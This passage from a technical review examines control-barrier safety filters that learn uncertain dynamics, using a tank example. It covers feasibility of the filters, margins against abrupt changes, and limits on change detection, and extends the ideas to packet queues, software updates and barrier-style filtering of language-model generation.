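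u ≤ 0.2 − (0.3 + 1.5) = −1.6

No available action meets this requirement. The proof of forward invariance assumes that the controller applies a permitted action at every moment, so it no longer applies, even though the error bound is correct. If the true inflow is 0.3, draining at 0.1 or more would satisfy the barrier condition, but the controller can't determine that.

Control engineers call a filter feasible when it permits at least one action. In this example, the filter becomes infeasible as soon as the level passes 0.2. A steeper function α only postpones the problem, because α is zero at the boundary whatever its slope. There the filter requires u ≤ −0.3 − e, which the pump can deliver only if the error bound e is at most 0.7. The controller therefore has to reduce e from 1.5 to 0.7 before the level reaches 1. If it doesn't, the solver finds no permitted action, and the outcome depends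 on the fallback the programmer chose. In the quadrotor simulations of AL-Sunni and colleagues, every collision under a competing adaptive filter followed this kind of solver failure.

### When a stronger action adds more doubt

An uncertain inflow is a problem only because the pump is limited, and a pump that could drain at 1.6 would solve it. Uncertainty about the pump itself is worse, because the possible error grows as the pump runs harder. If that uncertainty exceeds 100%, the error grows faster than the expected drainage, so a bigger pump of the same kind doesn't help.

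Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, work out exactly when their cone-constrained filter has a permitted action. Let w be the estimated effect of the action on dh/dt, and Σ the part of the Gaussian process's variance that comes from that effect. Suppose the controller acts with strength s in a direction d. The expected gain in dh/dt is s times w·d. For large s, the margin grows by about β√(dᵀΣd) for each unit of s, and the other terms in the barrier condition stay fixed. A strong enough action in direction d therefore meets the condition if

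w·d > β√(dᵀΣd)

The expected benefit of acting in some direction must exceed the error bound on that benefit. The controller can check all directions at once by computing the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ − wwᵀ, which is negative exactly when such a direction exists.

Without such a direction, the filter may still permit a weak action when the system is far enough from the safety limit. In the tank, with an estimated pump strength of 1 and error bounds of 1.2 on that strength and 0.3 on the inflow, the filter permits some action up to a level of about 0.53 and none above it. The level can rise past this threshold, so a filter that permits an action now may permit none a moment later.

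The inequality also assumes unlimited actions. If the pump's strength is uncertain by 0.9, the inequality holds, but at a level of 0.8 the filter has to drain at a nominal rate of 1.36, above this pump's maximum.

Castañeda and colleagues simulated cruise control with a car twice as heavy as the one in their model. They improved the model over seven runs and 189 measurements, stopping a run whenever the filter permitted no action. This always happened before the car came too close to the one in front, so it gave an early warning. But a car on a road would still be moving when the filter ran out of permitted actions.

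### Testing the brakes before they are needed

A controller is recursively feasible if having a permitted action now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. The 2022 algorithm of Castañeda and colleagues, which made the simulated car brake occasionally just to learn, is designed to have this property. The controller computes the eigenvalue at every step and uses the ordinary filter while it stays below a threshold slightly under zero. When the eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the controller acts in the best available direction, strongly enough to meet the barrier condition, and adds the result to its data.

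The controller also takes measurements at regular intervals, but these cover only the actions it is already taking, which may reveal little about the pump. A strong action makes the pump's effect stand out from the noise and the uncertain inflow. The proof uses this to show that measuring one strong enough action makes the eigenvalue negative again. The controller then always has a permitted action, and the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

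The inequality must already hold at the start, which requires a good initial model or a few measurements nearby. The action must affect dh/dt directly, and its estimated effect must never be zero. When the simulation started with informative data, the car never had to brake to learn, so how much the method interferes with driving depends on how much the engineer knows beforehand.

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* that the test actions may have to be arbitrarily large, which no real actuator allows. They also object that the controller might trigger infinitely many measurements in a finite time (Zeno behaviour), which no computer could carry out.

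### Switching between performance and learning

Lederer and colleagues consider systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u)

where the matrix A and the vector b are known, and f and g are unknown. The engineer must know a positive number g_min that g never falls below. With a single action, the feasibility condition becomes a simple ratio: the estimate of g divided by its error bound must be greater than 1.

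Most of the time, the controller carries out its task and changes the desired action only for safety. When the ratio falls to a threshold (1.2 in the simulations), the controller switches to learning for one measurement. If the planned action is too weak to be informative, the controller strengthens it in the safe direction to a size computed beforehand. The measurement should raise the ratio to at least 1.7. The ratio changes at a limited rate, so it takes a minimum time to fall back to 1.2, which rules out Zeno behaviour. A higher target makes measurements less frequent but requires stronger test actions.

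The proof as printed doesn't establish the figure of 1.7. It reduces the error bound to g_min/1.7, but the estimate may be too low by that same amount. If g equals g_min, the estimate can be 0.41 g_min with an error bound of 0.59 g_min, so their ratio is only 0.7. Reducing the error bound to g_min/2.7 would repair the proof but would require stronger test actions.

A second version of the algorithm works at fixed sampling times and with actions of limited size. It adds a margin for what may happen between samples. The limit on the actions must be high enough for both safety and learning.

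The guarantee also covers only the interval between consecutive triggered measurements, so the failure probabilities can add up, as they do for Dhiman and colleagues. In the simulation, δ is 0.01 and there are 116 measurements, so the summed bound exceeds 1 and no guarantee remains for the whole run. A smaller δ would restore a guarantee but widen the margins somewhat.

In this cruise-control simulation, the car followed almost the same path as with an exact model. A version that took measurements at regular intervals, without the stronger test actions, ran out of permitted actions after about 6 seconds. With a sampling time of 0.01 seconds, the test actions sometimes braked the car where the continuous version accelerated, and the car never reached its target speed, even when it was far from the car in front. At 0.0001 seconds, the car came almost as close to the safety limit as in the continuous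 version.

### Starting with no permitted action

*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the filter have a permitted action at the start. The controller needs no prior model and no backup controller. Whenever the filter permits no action, the controller takes the one with the highest upper bound on dh/dt (the estimate plus the margin), which would be the safest action if all the uncertainty turned out favourably. It applies this action briefly, measures the result, updates the model and checks whether the filter now permits an action.

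The proof assumes that at every state some action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of ε. The highest upper bound must therefore exceed the condition by at least ε. The lower bound for the same action falls short of the condition, since otherwise the filter would have permitted the action. The two bounds are therefore at least ε apart, which means the effect of every test action is still quite uncertain. Measuring these actions quickly reduces the uncertainty, so the infeasible phase must end after a finite number of measurements.

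Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, have the filter itself keep a surplus of ε/2 and derive the number of measurements that is always enough. For a system with one state and a gradient of length 1, it is

N = 32β²κ/(ε² ln(1 + 1/s²))

where κ is the maximum information gain and s the scale of the noise. All N measurements have to fit into the time before the system could reach the boundary. If the state moves at a speed of at most V, the time between measurements can be at most h/(VN). The 2025 paper prints its version of this inequality the wrong way round, but the text makes clear that sampling must be fast.

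In the tank, a true inflow of 0.3 and a pump that can drain at 1 give ε = 0.7. With a norm bound of 2, s = 0.05, κ = 10 and δ = 0.05, N is about 560. If the pump can also fill at 1 and the inflow is known to be at most 1.8, V is 2.8. From a level of 0.2, the controller must then measure every 0.0005 time units. If the true inflow were 0.93, ε would be 0.07, and N would be a hundred times larger for the same κ. Restricting the actions would lower V, but it could also reduce ε, on which N depends much more strongly.

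Capone and colleagues consider the theoretical number of measurements conservative and used 100,000 per second in their simulations. In cruise control, the filter often had no permitted action at first but recovered after about 6 seconds, and the car kept its distance throughout. For a quadrotor near the ground, recovery took about 2 seconds. They also ran 100 simulations from random starting states at each of several sampling rates. At low rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random test actions did.

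These rates are far from current practice. Castañeda and colleagues' filter averaged 7.4 ms per step on a laptop, 740 times the interval between measurements here. The quadrotor was also unrealistically powerful, with enough thrust to accelerate at up to about 1,500 times gravity. None of the three groups tested its method on hardware.

| Method | Needed at the start | Limits on the action | Timing of measurements |
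|---|---|---|---|
| Castañeda and colleagues | A direction whose effect is known well enough | Not covered by the proof | Whenever needed, with no minimum interval |
| Lederer and colleagues | A ratio above 1 | Allowed if high enough | A guaranteed minimum interval |
| Capone and colleagues | A state inside the safe set | Required, so that the speed is bounded | Fast enough to finish before the boundary |

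### Is h a barrier for the true system?

All three guarantees, like that of Taylor and colleagues, depend on h being a valid barrier function for the true system. In the tank, an error bound of 1.5 allows for an inflow of up to 1.8. If the inflow is actually 1.2, the pump cannot stop the level from rising past 1, however much the controller learns. An engineer can't tell from the filter's output whether the controller has yet to find a safe action or none exists.

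The cruise-control example shows how easily the premise can fail. All three groups used h = z − 1.8v, where z is the gap and v is the car's speed, with the front car at 14 m/s and a target speed of 24 m/s. At the boundary, the car can keep h from falling only by braking at a rate of at least (v − 14)/1.8, which is 5.6 m/s² at the target speed. Most cars can brake this hard on a dry road. A car that can brake at only 3.9 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, can rely on this h only up to 21 m/s. Whether h is valid therefore depends on the grip, which the controller may have to learn.

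Castañeda and colleagues assume that there is always a safe action. They argue that this holds for a large class of systems if the engineer knows which motions the actuators can control. Lederer and colleagues give the assumption a firmer basis. In their approach, the engineer designs h for the known linear part of the system, and because g is at least g_min, a strong enough action can always offset f, provided the actuators can produce it.

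Capone and colleagues also need the surplus ε. They show that an ordinary barrier function with α(h) = ah provides it if the engineer accepts a slightly larger safe set, in which h may fall to −ε/a. With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, the tank's level could reach 1.1, so the rim has to be higher than that.

### Are the test actions harmless and informative?

The test actions of Castañeda and colleagues meet the barrier condition, but h covers only the gap to the car in front. Sudden braking on an open road meets this condition but may surprise the driver behind.

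Capone and colleagues expect their test actions to be harmless because each is the safest choice on optimistic assumptions. With no data and no prior model, however, the estimated effect of the tank's pump is zero, and the optimistic upper bound is the same for filling at full power as for draining at full power, so the controller has to guess. The bound is always highest at a limit of the actuators, so the controller never starts with a gentle test. A wrong first guess doesn't invalidate the proof, because the action lasts only 0.0005 time units, in which the level can rise by at most 0.0014.

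Such a short test is informative only if the actuator responds at once. Car brakes typically need a tenth of a second or more to build up force. A measurement taken 0.00001 seconds after the command would show almost no effect, and the model would learn that braking does almost nothing. An engineer could add the braking force to the state, but the proof of Castañeda and colleagues requires the command to affect dh/dt directly, and with this change it no longer would.

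## What happens between an abrupt change and its detection

A controller can detect a change in the dynamics only after it happens. Suppose someone opens a valve above the tank while the level is near its limit. Until the extra inflow shows up in the measurements, the filter checks actions using an outdated estimate, so the level may pass the limit.

Researchers protect the system during this interval by making it learn faster or by setting aside a margin beforehand. Taylor and Ames require a gain high enough for the system to "adapt quickly enough" from its starting point, and AL-Sunni and colleagues designed their look-back filter to relearn the dynamics within a few steps. In support of a margin, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, warn that if the controller checks for trouble only at the boundary, "any non-zero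 delay in response will lead to violation of safety". Researchers disagree about whether fast learning can make such a margin unnecessary.

### How much margin a delay uses up

Let the tank's level be 0.8, so h = 0.2, with a known inflow of 0.3. The inflow then jumps by 1 without the controller noticing. Assume that the pump is strong enough to handle the new inflow once the controller knows about it. If the desired action always exceeds the filter's limit, the filter returns that limit and

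dh/dt = −h − 1

The solution is h = 1.2e^(−t) − 1, which reaches zero after ln 1.2, or 0.18 time units.

For α(h) = ah and a jump of size Δ, the equation becomes dh/dt = −ah − Δ. Solving it from a starting value h₀ shows that the system survives a delay τ if

h₀ ≥ (Δ/a)(e^(aτ) − 1)

For short delays the right-hand side is close to Δτ. With Δ = 1, a = 1 and a delay of 0.1, h must be at least 0.105 when the jump occurs. Equivalently, the controller has (1/a)ln(1 + ah₀/Δ) time units to respond, which is zero if the system is already at the boundary.

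Because the jump may come at any moment, the filter has to keep h large enough all the time. It can do so by applying the barrier condition to h − m instead of h. This filter starts pushing back as soon as h drops below m, so a slightly smaller margin is enough:

m = (Δ/a)(1 − e^(−aτ))

In the example, m is 0.095. If the controller never detects the jump, m rises to Δ/a = 1, the whole tank. A fixed worst-case margin would therefore leave none of the tank usable, whereas detecting the jump within 0.1 time units leaves about nine tenths of it.

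The margin also takes time to recover after a jump, so if harmful jumps can occur every P time units, m must be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − e^(−aP)). With P = 1, m rises from 0.095 to 0.151. An engineer therefore needs a limit on both the frequency and the size of the jumps.

### Why the delay cannot be zero

A jump in the inflow immediately changes how fast the level moves, but not the level itself. Until the first reading after the jump, the controller has the same data as if nothing had happened, so it takes the same action, whatever algorithm it runs. With 100 readings per time unit, this wait can last up to 0.01 time units. Because of noise, detecting the jump usually takes several readings, and the computer and actuator add further delays.

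Garg and colleagues combine detection with a margin to protect a quadrotor when an attacker takes over one of its motors. Their program estimates dh/dt from two readings a millisecond apart and raises an alarm if h is falling too fast. In their simulation, the tilt must stay below 0.3 radians, and the program starts checking at about 0.26, which leaves some room for a late response. After an alarm, the controller relies on the other three motors for the longest time an attack can last. The engineer must know this maximum, which was 0.934 seconds in the simulation.

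The quadrotor hovered near its target height of 5 metres throughout the attacks when it used the detector, but crashed without it. With a controller that always assumed an attack, it crashed even when no attack occurred. Garg and colleagues attribute this second crash to the controller's excessive caution and to a starting state that didn't meet its requirements, so the crash is weak evidence against fixed margins in general.

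The detector also provably misses no attack that could make the system unsafe, assuming a bound on the second derivative of h. If an attack acts directly on dh/dt, that rate jumps and no such bound exists at that instant. For up to a millisecond, the program then averages the old rate with the new one and may underestimate the danger. The margin has to cover this delay too.

### How quickly any detector can respond

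With noisy readings, a detector that responds faster also raises more false alarms. The standard test is CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. Suppose a jump would shift the average reading by μ standard deviations of the noise. For a reading x standard deviations above the old average, the detector adds μ(x − μ/2) to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The added terms average −μ²/2 before the jump, so the total stays low, and +μ²/2 afterward, so it tends to rise.

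Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do much better. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, states the bound as

average delay ≥ ln(M)/I, to leading order for large M

Here M is the average number of readings between false alarms, and I, the information per reading, measures how well one reading distinguishes the new situation from the old one. The delay is an average over the noise after the jump, assuming the worst moment of change and the worst earlier readings. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports a similar bound by Lai for a less strict criterion that averages over the earlier readings.

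*Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) calculates that I is μ²/2 when the average of normally distributed readings shifts by μ standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125. With one false alarm per million readings, the formula gives a delay of 13.8/0.125, or about 110 readings. At 50 readings per second, the delay is 2.2 seconds and a false alarm occurs on average about every five and a half hours.

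The leading-order formula overestimates the delay here. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the delays of CUSUM, which Moustakides proved exactly optimal in 1986. For the same shift and one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the average delay is 48.6 readings, while the formula gives 74. Extrapolating the paper's figures to one false alarm per million readings gives a delay of about 85 readings, or 1.7 seconds, which is still a long time for a car or a quadrotor.

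A safety margin should be based on a delay that the detector rarely exceeds, rather than on its average delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on such a delay. If an engineer wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million readings and a 99% chance of detecting the change within that delay, the bound for a shift of half a standard deviation is about 74 readings. The bound is probably loose, because even the average delay of CUSUM is about 120 readings at such a low false-alarm rate.

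These figures also assume that the detector knows the distribution of readings before and after the jump. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a bound for the case where the engineer knows only a class of possible distributions. The information then depends on the distance between the new distribution and the closest one that counts as normal. With a noise deviation of 1, a jump in inflow from exactly 0.3 to 0.8 is a shift of 0.5. If any inflow up to 0.5 counts as normal, the shift is only 0.3, and detection takes about 2.8 times as long.

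### Which jumps need the largest margin

Detectors find large jumps faster, but large jumps also use up the margin faster. The table combines the delays computed by Moustakides and colleagues with the margin rule. It assumes a flow meter with a noise deviation of 1, 50 readings per time unit, one false alarm per 10,000 readings and a = 1.

| Jump in inflow | Average delay in readings | Delay in time units | Margin with detection | Margin without detection |
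|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 605 | 12.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Detection does not help against the smallest jump, because the level has almost reached its new resting point by the time the jump is detected. A fixed margin of 0.1 is the practical choice in that case. For the largest jump, detection reduces the required margin by about three quarters. The jump of 0.5 needs the largest margin of the three, because it is hard to detect and still does considerable harm. The margin grows again for very large jumps, because the controller has to wait for at least one reading, and an inflow that jumps by 20 raises the level by about 0.4 in that time.

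The margins in the table cover only the average delay. An engineer who wants safety in nearly every case needs bigger margins for the two larger jumps, though never more than the values in the last column.

### What a higher adaptation gain can do

Taylor and Ames's adaptive barrier has no separate detector, but the same trade-off appears in its proof. The proof requires the composite function H = h_a − θ̃²/(2Γ) to be at least zero, where θ̃ is the error in the estimate and Γ is the gain. If θ jumps, h_a is unchanged at first, but the error is suddenly larger. The proof still applies from that moment if

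|θ̃| ≤ √(2Γh_a)

In the tank, with a gain of 26 and h_a = 0.2, the tolerated error is 3.2. An abrupt change that makes a perfect estimate wrong by 1 is harmless, and h_a falls only to 0.18 before the estimate catches up. At h_a = 0.01, the tolerated error is 0.72, and the same change takes the level 0.009 past its limit. A gain of 50 would have prevented this. At h_a = 0.001 the required gain is 500, and at the boundary the tolerated error is zero for every gain.

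The controller also can't determine how large a jump it can tolerate, because an existing error of unknown size may already take up part of the tolerance. The method ensures that H doesn't fall between jumps, but not that it recovers, so the effects of several small jumps may add up.

In the version that makes h_a constant beyond a distance w from the boundary, the highest value of h_a is w², so the tolerated error never exceeds w√(2Γ). The error tolerated in the proof is therefore no larger for a car 100 metres behind the one in front than for a car at distance w from the safety limit, although the first car has far more time to respond.

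Kamaldar's composite method is the best case for fast learning, because it adapts faster as h approaches zero. A jump in θ raises the energy function V_c by only a finite amount, so in continuous time the method keeps the system safe after a jump of any finite size, from any starting point inside the boundary. But if the inflow jumps by 1 when the level is at h = 0.005, and the next reading comes 0.01 time units later, the level is already over the limit by then. Fast learning can replace the margin only if the controller measures and acts continuously, which no computer does.

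Learning can remove protection that the system had at the start. Suppose an engineer knows that a tank's inflow lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A filter that guards against this whole range protects the tank immediately if the inflow jumps from 0.33 to 0.6. With set-membership estimation and a tolerance of 0.05, a reading of 0.33 narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.38, so the filter no longer guards against that jump. As AL-Sunni and colleagues point out, such a range never widens again, so the first reading after the jump rules out every remaining value. The engineer could then reset the range, but by that time the level has already been rising too fast.

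AL-Sunni and colleagues also mention newer versions for parameters that vary over time. One version requires a limit on that variation. If the inflow can jump by Δ at any moment and the filter must always be right, its error bound can never shrink below Δ.

### Jumps in time and jumps in state

Two kinds of jump in the inflow violate different assumptions. Opening a valve changes the inflow at every level from then on. A second pipe at a level of 0.9 changes the inflow only when the level is above 0.9, but does so each time the level rises past that point.

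After an abrupt change in the dynamics, the old measurements no longer describe the system. Suppose a Gaussian process has 90 readings of 0.3 from before the valve opened and 10 readings of 0.6 from afterwards, all at the same level and with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean at that level is 0.33 and its standard deviation is only 0.005, so the true inflow is 54 standard deviations from the mean. Error cones at least reveal the conflict between old and new readings. If L = 2 and the readings are exact, the inflow can differ by at most 0.02 between levels 0.01 apart, so readings of 0.3 at one and 0.6 at the other can't both be right.

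After a jump in state, the old measurements stay correct, but no finite L exists. Continuous kernels can't accommodate the jump either, since every function f in a kernel's space satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′))

If the kernel is continuous, the square root shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x, so f can't jump.

| Assumption | The inflow jumps at some moment | The inflow jumps at a level of 0.9 |
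|---|---|---|
| Known equations with unknown constants | The constants change, and a narrowed range may exclude the new values | The equations are wrong unless they include the step |
| Bounded kernel norm | The bound may hold before and after, but old readings distort the mean | The inflow lies outside the space of every continuous kernel |
| Known Lipschitz bound | L stays correct, but cones from old readings are wrong | No finite L exists |
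| Slow drift | The limit on the rate fails, and the error bound is wrong until the estimate catches up | The same happens each time the level passes 0.9 |
| Known list of regimes | Holds if the new regime is on the list, but the filter may need time to recognise it | Holds if both regimes are listed, with no delay if the filter knows where they meet |
| Bounded failure rate | The long-run average may hold while the misses cluster after the jump | The misses may cluster just above 0.9 |

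### Kernels with built-in breaks

A Gaussian process can allow for a jump if its kernel contains a break. The simplest change-point kernel equals an ordinary kernel when both inputs lie on the same side of the break and zero when they lie on opposite sides, so measurements from one side don't affect predictions on the other. For the second pipe, a kernel that is constant on each side of 0.9 gives the inflow a norm of only 0.67. But the engineer has to know where the pipe is, because if the break is at 0.95, the jump at 0.9 is outside the kernel's space again. *Active Learning for Multiple Change Point Detection in Non-stationary Time Series* (2025) criticizes kernels that treat separate regions as independent because the user must specify the number and locations of the breaks in advance.

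Garnett, Osborne and Roberts, in *Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints*, removed the need to know when a change occurs by treating its time as unknown and averaging the predictions over possible times. Their method assumes at most one change within a window of fixed length. They aimed to predict well through a change, whether or not the method could locate it. Reece, Garnett and colleagues (2015), in *Anomaly Detection and Removal Using Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, use one process for the physical signal and another for a fault, and assume that only one fault occurs at a time. Most earlier models assume instantaneous changes, according to *Change Surfaces for Expressive Multidimensional Changepoints and Counterfactual Prediction* (2018), which allows gradual transitions.

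None of these methods has a barrier guarantee, and a safety filter would face two further problems. Just after a known break, the filter has no relevant data, so the standard deviation returns to its starting value. With a deviation of 1 and a margin of three deviations, the tank's pump would have to drain at more than 3. If the time of the break is unknown and jumps are rare, the margin may not cover them at all. For example, if the inflow has a 0.1% chance of jumping between one reading and the next, a margin that holds with 99% probability can exclude every jump and still be correct.

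### Barriers for systems with known switches

A hybrid system moves smoothly within each of several modes and switches between them when certain conditions, called guards, are met. For example, a walking robot switches modes when its foot touches the ground. AL-Sunni and colleagues describe barrier methods for such systems, which use a separate safety condition for each mode but require the engineer to specify the hybrid structure. If the tank's filter is programmed with the rule that the inflow is 0.6 whenever the level is above 0.9, it can switch to that value as soon as the level crosses 0.9. Because the measured level shows which mode applies, the only remaining detection delay is the time between readings.

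When someone opens a valve, there is no guard that the controller can observe. A filter that has a list of the possible modes still need not wait for detection if it chooses an action that is safe in all of them. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) applies this idea to sensor faults and attacks on sensors. The method finds the set of safe actions for each fault pattern on a list, and an action in all of these sets is safe whichever pattern occurs. Choosing an action that is safe under every model in AL-Sunni and colleagues' bank has the same effect.

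*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes only a maximum size for the disturbance. It proves that, for its safety margin, a single action meets the barrier condition under every disturbance up to that size. The same action therefore works before and after any jump within that limit, so the controller does not need to detect the jump.

These guarantees cover only the listed patterns or the stated maximum, and they require that a common safe action exist. In the tank, inflows of 0.3 and 1.3 share a safe action if the pump is strong enough, since draining fast enough for the higher inflow is also safe for the lower one. If the fault might instead reverse the pump's direction, a command that drains the tank with the normal pump would fill it with the reversed one. At the limit, with an inflow of 0.3, u must be −0.3 or below if the pump is normal and 0.3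 or above if it is reversed. No single action is safe in both cases, so the filter must keep the level far enough from the limit to allow the pump's direction to be identified.

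## Do software systems and language models meet the assumptions?

Most of the methods described so far come from research on physical machines, whose states are numbers such as positions and speeds. Computing systems also have some numerical states, such as the number of requests waiting for a server. But many of their failures start when a setting, a permission or a software version changes in a single step.

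### Queues, servers and power

A queue of data packets behaves much like the tank. Packets flow in, a network link drains them by sending them on, and the router can also drop some. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, apply a barrier condition to such queues. If q packets are waiting, the limit is Q and at most A can arrive in the next time step, the filter must remove at least

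q + A − Q

packets in that step. With a limit of 100, 80 packets waiting and up to 30 arrivals, it has to remove at least 10.

This filter needs a limit on the number of arrivals, A, rather than a kernel norm or a Lipschitz bound, because the queue equation is simple counting and arrivals are the main unknown. A rate limiter can enforce that limit. For example, one that admits 10 packets per step plus a burst of 20 makes A equal to 30. Where no such limit is enforced, Bilal and colleagues estimate A from a high quantile of recent arrivals plus a margin. This is a form of learning during operation, but future traffic can exceed the estimate. If 60 packets arrive in the example, the queue reaches 130, the program records a breach, and the guarantee does not hold for that step.

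Unlike a car, a router can block its inflow by dropping packets. If it may drop as many as necessary, it can always keep the queue within its limit. If the operator restricts dropping, there may be no permitted action that does this. The filter then chooses an action that keeps the violation small and reports the size of the violation.

Bilal and colleagues tested the method in a Python simulation. When a deliberately bad controller starved some of the traffic, the filter shortened the longest delays and restored throughput. With reasonable controllers, it changed little. Checking 128 queues took an average of 37 microseconds of each one-millisecond time step. They left tests on real network equipment for future work. Such equipment may send fewer packets than the filter requests.

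*Data Center Server Provision* (2015) proves a similar limit without a barrier function. A server receives no new requests once its queue passes a threshold, and at most a fixed number can arrive in each time slot. The queue can therefore exceed the threshold by no more than that number.

Many other controllers for computing systems aim for good performance but offer no proof of invariance. *SLO-Scaler* (Wang, Sun and Huang, 2026) uses a neural network to forecast traffic and response times, then adds or removes copies of a service. In tests with bursty traffic, the service missed its performance targets 29% to 56% less often than with other methods and used 18% to 33% fewer copies. Similar feedback loops control electrical power. *LPV Control for Dynamic Power Capping in High-Performance Computing under Mixed Workloads* (2026) describes a controller that measures a program's progress and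 adjusts the processor's power limit. *PALS* (2026) adjusts power limits on the chips that run language models, and describes the relation between power and performance as highly non-linear.

Traffic and queue lengths are fairly smooth when they are the sum of many small, independent events. If 10,000 independent requests arrive per second on average, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%. With 100 requests per second, it varies by about 10%. Mathematicians therefore approximate busy queues with continuous random paths. The best control action may still not be smooth. *Diffusion approximations for controlled stochastic networks* (2006) notes that the optimal control can jump in the limit, although the control terms are Lipschitz at every finite scale.

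Adding up many events doesn't help if they happen together. When a data centre trains an AI model, the chips all compute together and then pause together. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) describes the resulting steep ramps and regular swings in power demand, and warns that a sudden ramp can push the electricity grid's frequency below acceptable limits.

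### Thresholds, retries and updates

A server's delays can multiply its traffic. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second and users send 990. Each user's program waits one second for an answer before trying again, and retries up to three times. With 990 requests in the queue, a new request gets its answer after 0.99 seconds, but with 1,010 it takes 1.01 seconds, and the program has already sent a second request. If the server also works through the abandoned requests, traffic can climb to 3,960 requests per second. This retry storm can continue long after the original cause of the delay is gone.

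The extra traffic resembles the tank's second pipe. Because queue lengths are whole numbers, a finite L exists, but it is too large to be useful. If all 2,970 extra requests per second appear when the queue grows from 1,000 to 1,001, L must be at least 2,970. A measurement at a queue length of 901 then allows for up to 297,000 extra requests per second at 1,001. The limit of three retries gives a much lower bound of 2,970 at every queue length.

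An update, like the valve above the tank, can change the system's behaviour in every state at once. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of outages at Google to changes in a live system. The figure comes from one company and is ten years old, but it suggests that abrupt regime changes are a main cause of failure in such systems.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the software supplied 20 input values, and the update made it try to read a 21st. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the fault could not be detected from their results. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed computers could not download the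 correction, which in control terms means the fault had also disabled the actuator, and technicians had to repair those computers by hand.

Attackers can also change a system's inputs abruptly. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), a report by the news site Nippon.com, hacking attacks on companies' computer systems in Japan rose explosively, particularly from October 2026 on, and many of the attackers used AI tools. On 12 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". An engineer who uses data from earlier months to set a limit on attack traffic can therefore set it far too low.

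### States without a natural distance

A Lipschitz bound L depends on the distance between states. That distance is obvious for a tank or a queue, but for two sets of permissions or two versions of a program, L has no meaning until someone chooses a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of states.

Suppose a service has 20 on-off settings, and an engineer wants to predict the share of requests that will fail. One natural metric counts the settings that differ between two configurations. If a single setting disconnects the database, changing it alone can raise the failure rate from 0 to 100%, so L must be 1. Measuring one configuration then gives no information about any other, so the engineer would have to test all roughly one million configurations.

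The engineer could instead define the distance between two configurations as the difference in their failure rates. L is then 1 by definition, and the bound is as tight as possible. However, computing this distance requires the failure rates the engineer wanted to predict.

A more useful metric gives each setting a weight, such as 0.001 for the colour of a button and 1 for the database connection. With L = 1, a test of one configuration gives a tight bound for others that differ only in minor settings. The engineer sets the weights from knowledge of the software, and they fail if two changes are harmless separately but not together. The CrowdStrike crash resulted from such a combination of software released in February and an update released in July. Gaussian processes have the same problem, because their kernel also needs a measure of similarity between states.

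Forward invariance requires only that every allowed action lead from a safe state to a safe state, so it doesn't need a metric. If the rules for permissions are known exactly, a program can check in advance whether each change would make customer records public. This becomes difficult when the engineer has to learn the effect of a change from the effects of other changes. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) says that engineers of self-adapting software lacked a standard set of formally defined properties to verify while a system runs.

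### Barrier filters for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Three recent studies apply ideas from safe control to this process. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) change the model's internal computation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) checks and replaces the model's actions.

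| Study | State | Action | Safety function | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | The numbers computed at one layer for the latest token | A change to those numbers | The score of a trained classifier | The score, under a one-step approximation |
| Singh and colleagues | Token positions in an idealised network | A change to the first token | A limit minus a toxicity score | The score, in continuous time |
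| Pandya and colleagues | An encoding of recent text observations and actions | Text, such as a steering choice | A learned forecast of the smallest future distance from failure | Simulated collisions and spending, with no proof for the trained network |

None of the three methods learns dynamics during operation. Tran and colleagues' filter comes closest because it measures how the internal state changed between the last two tokens. But it uses this difference only for the current step and does not keep a model that improves with data.

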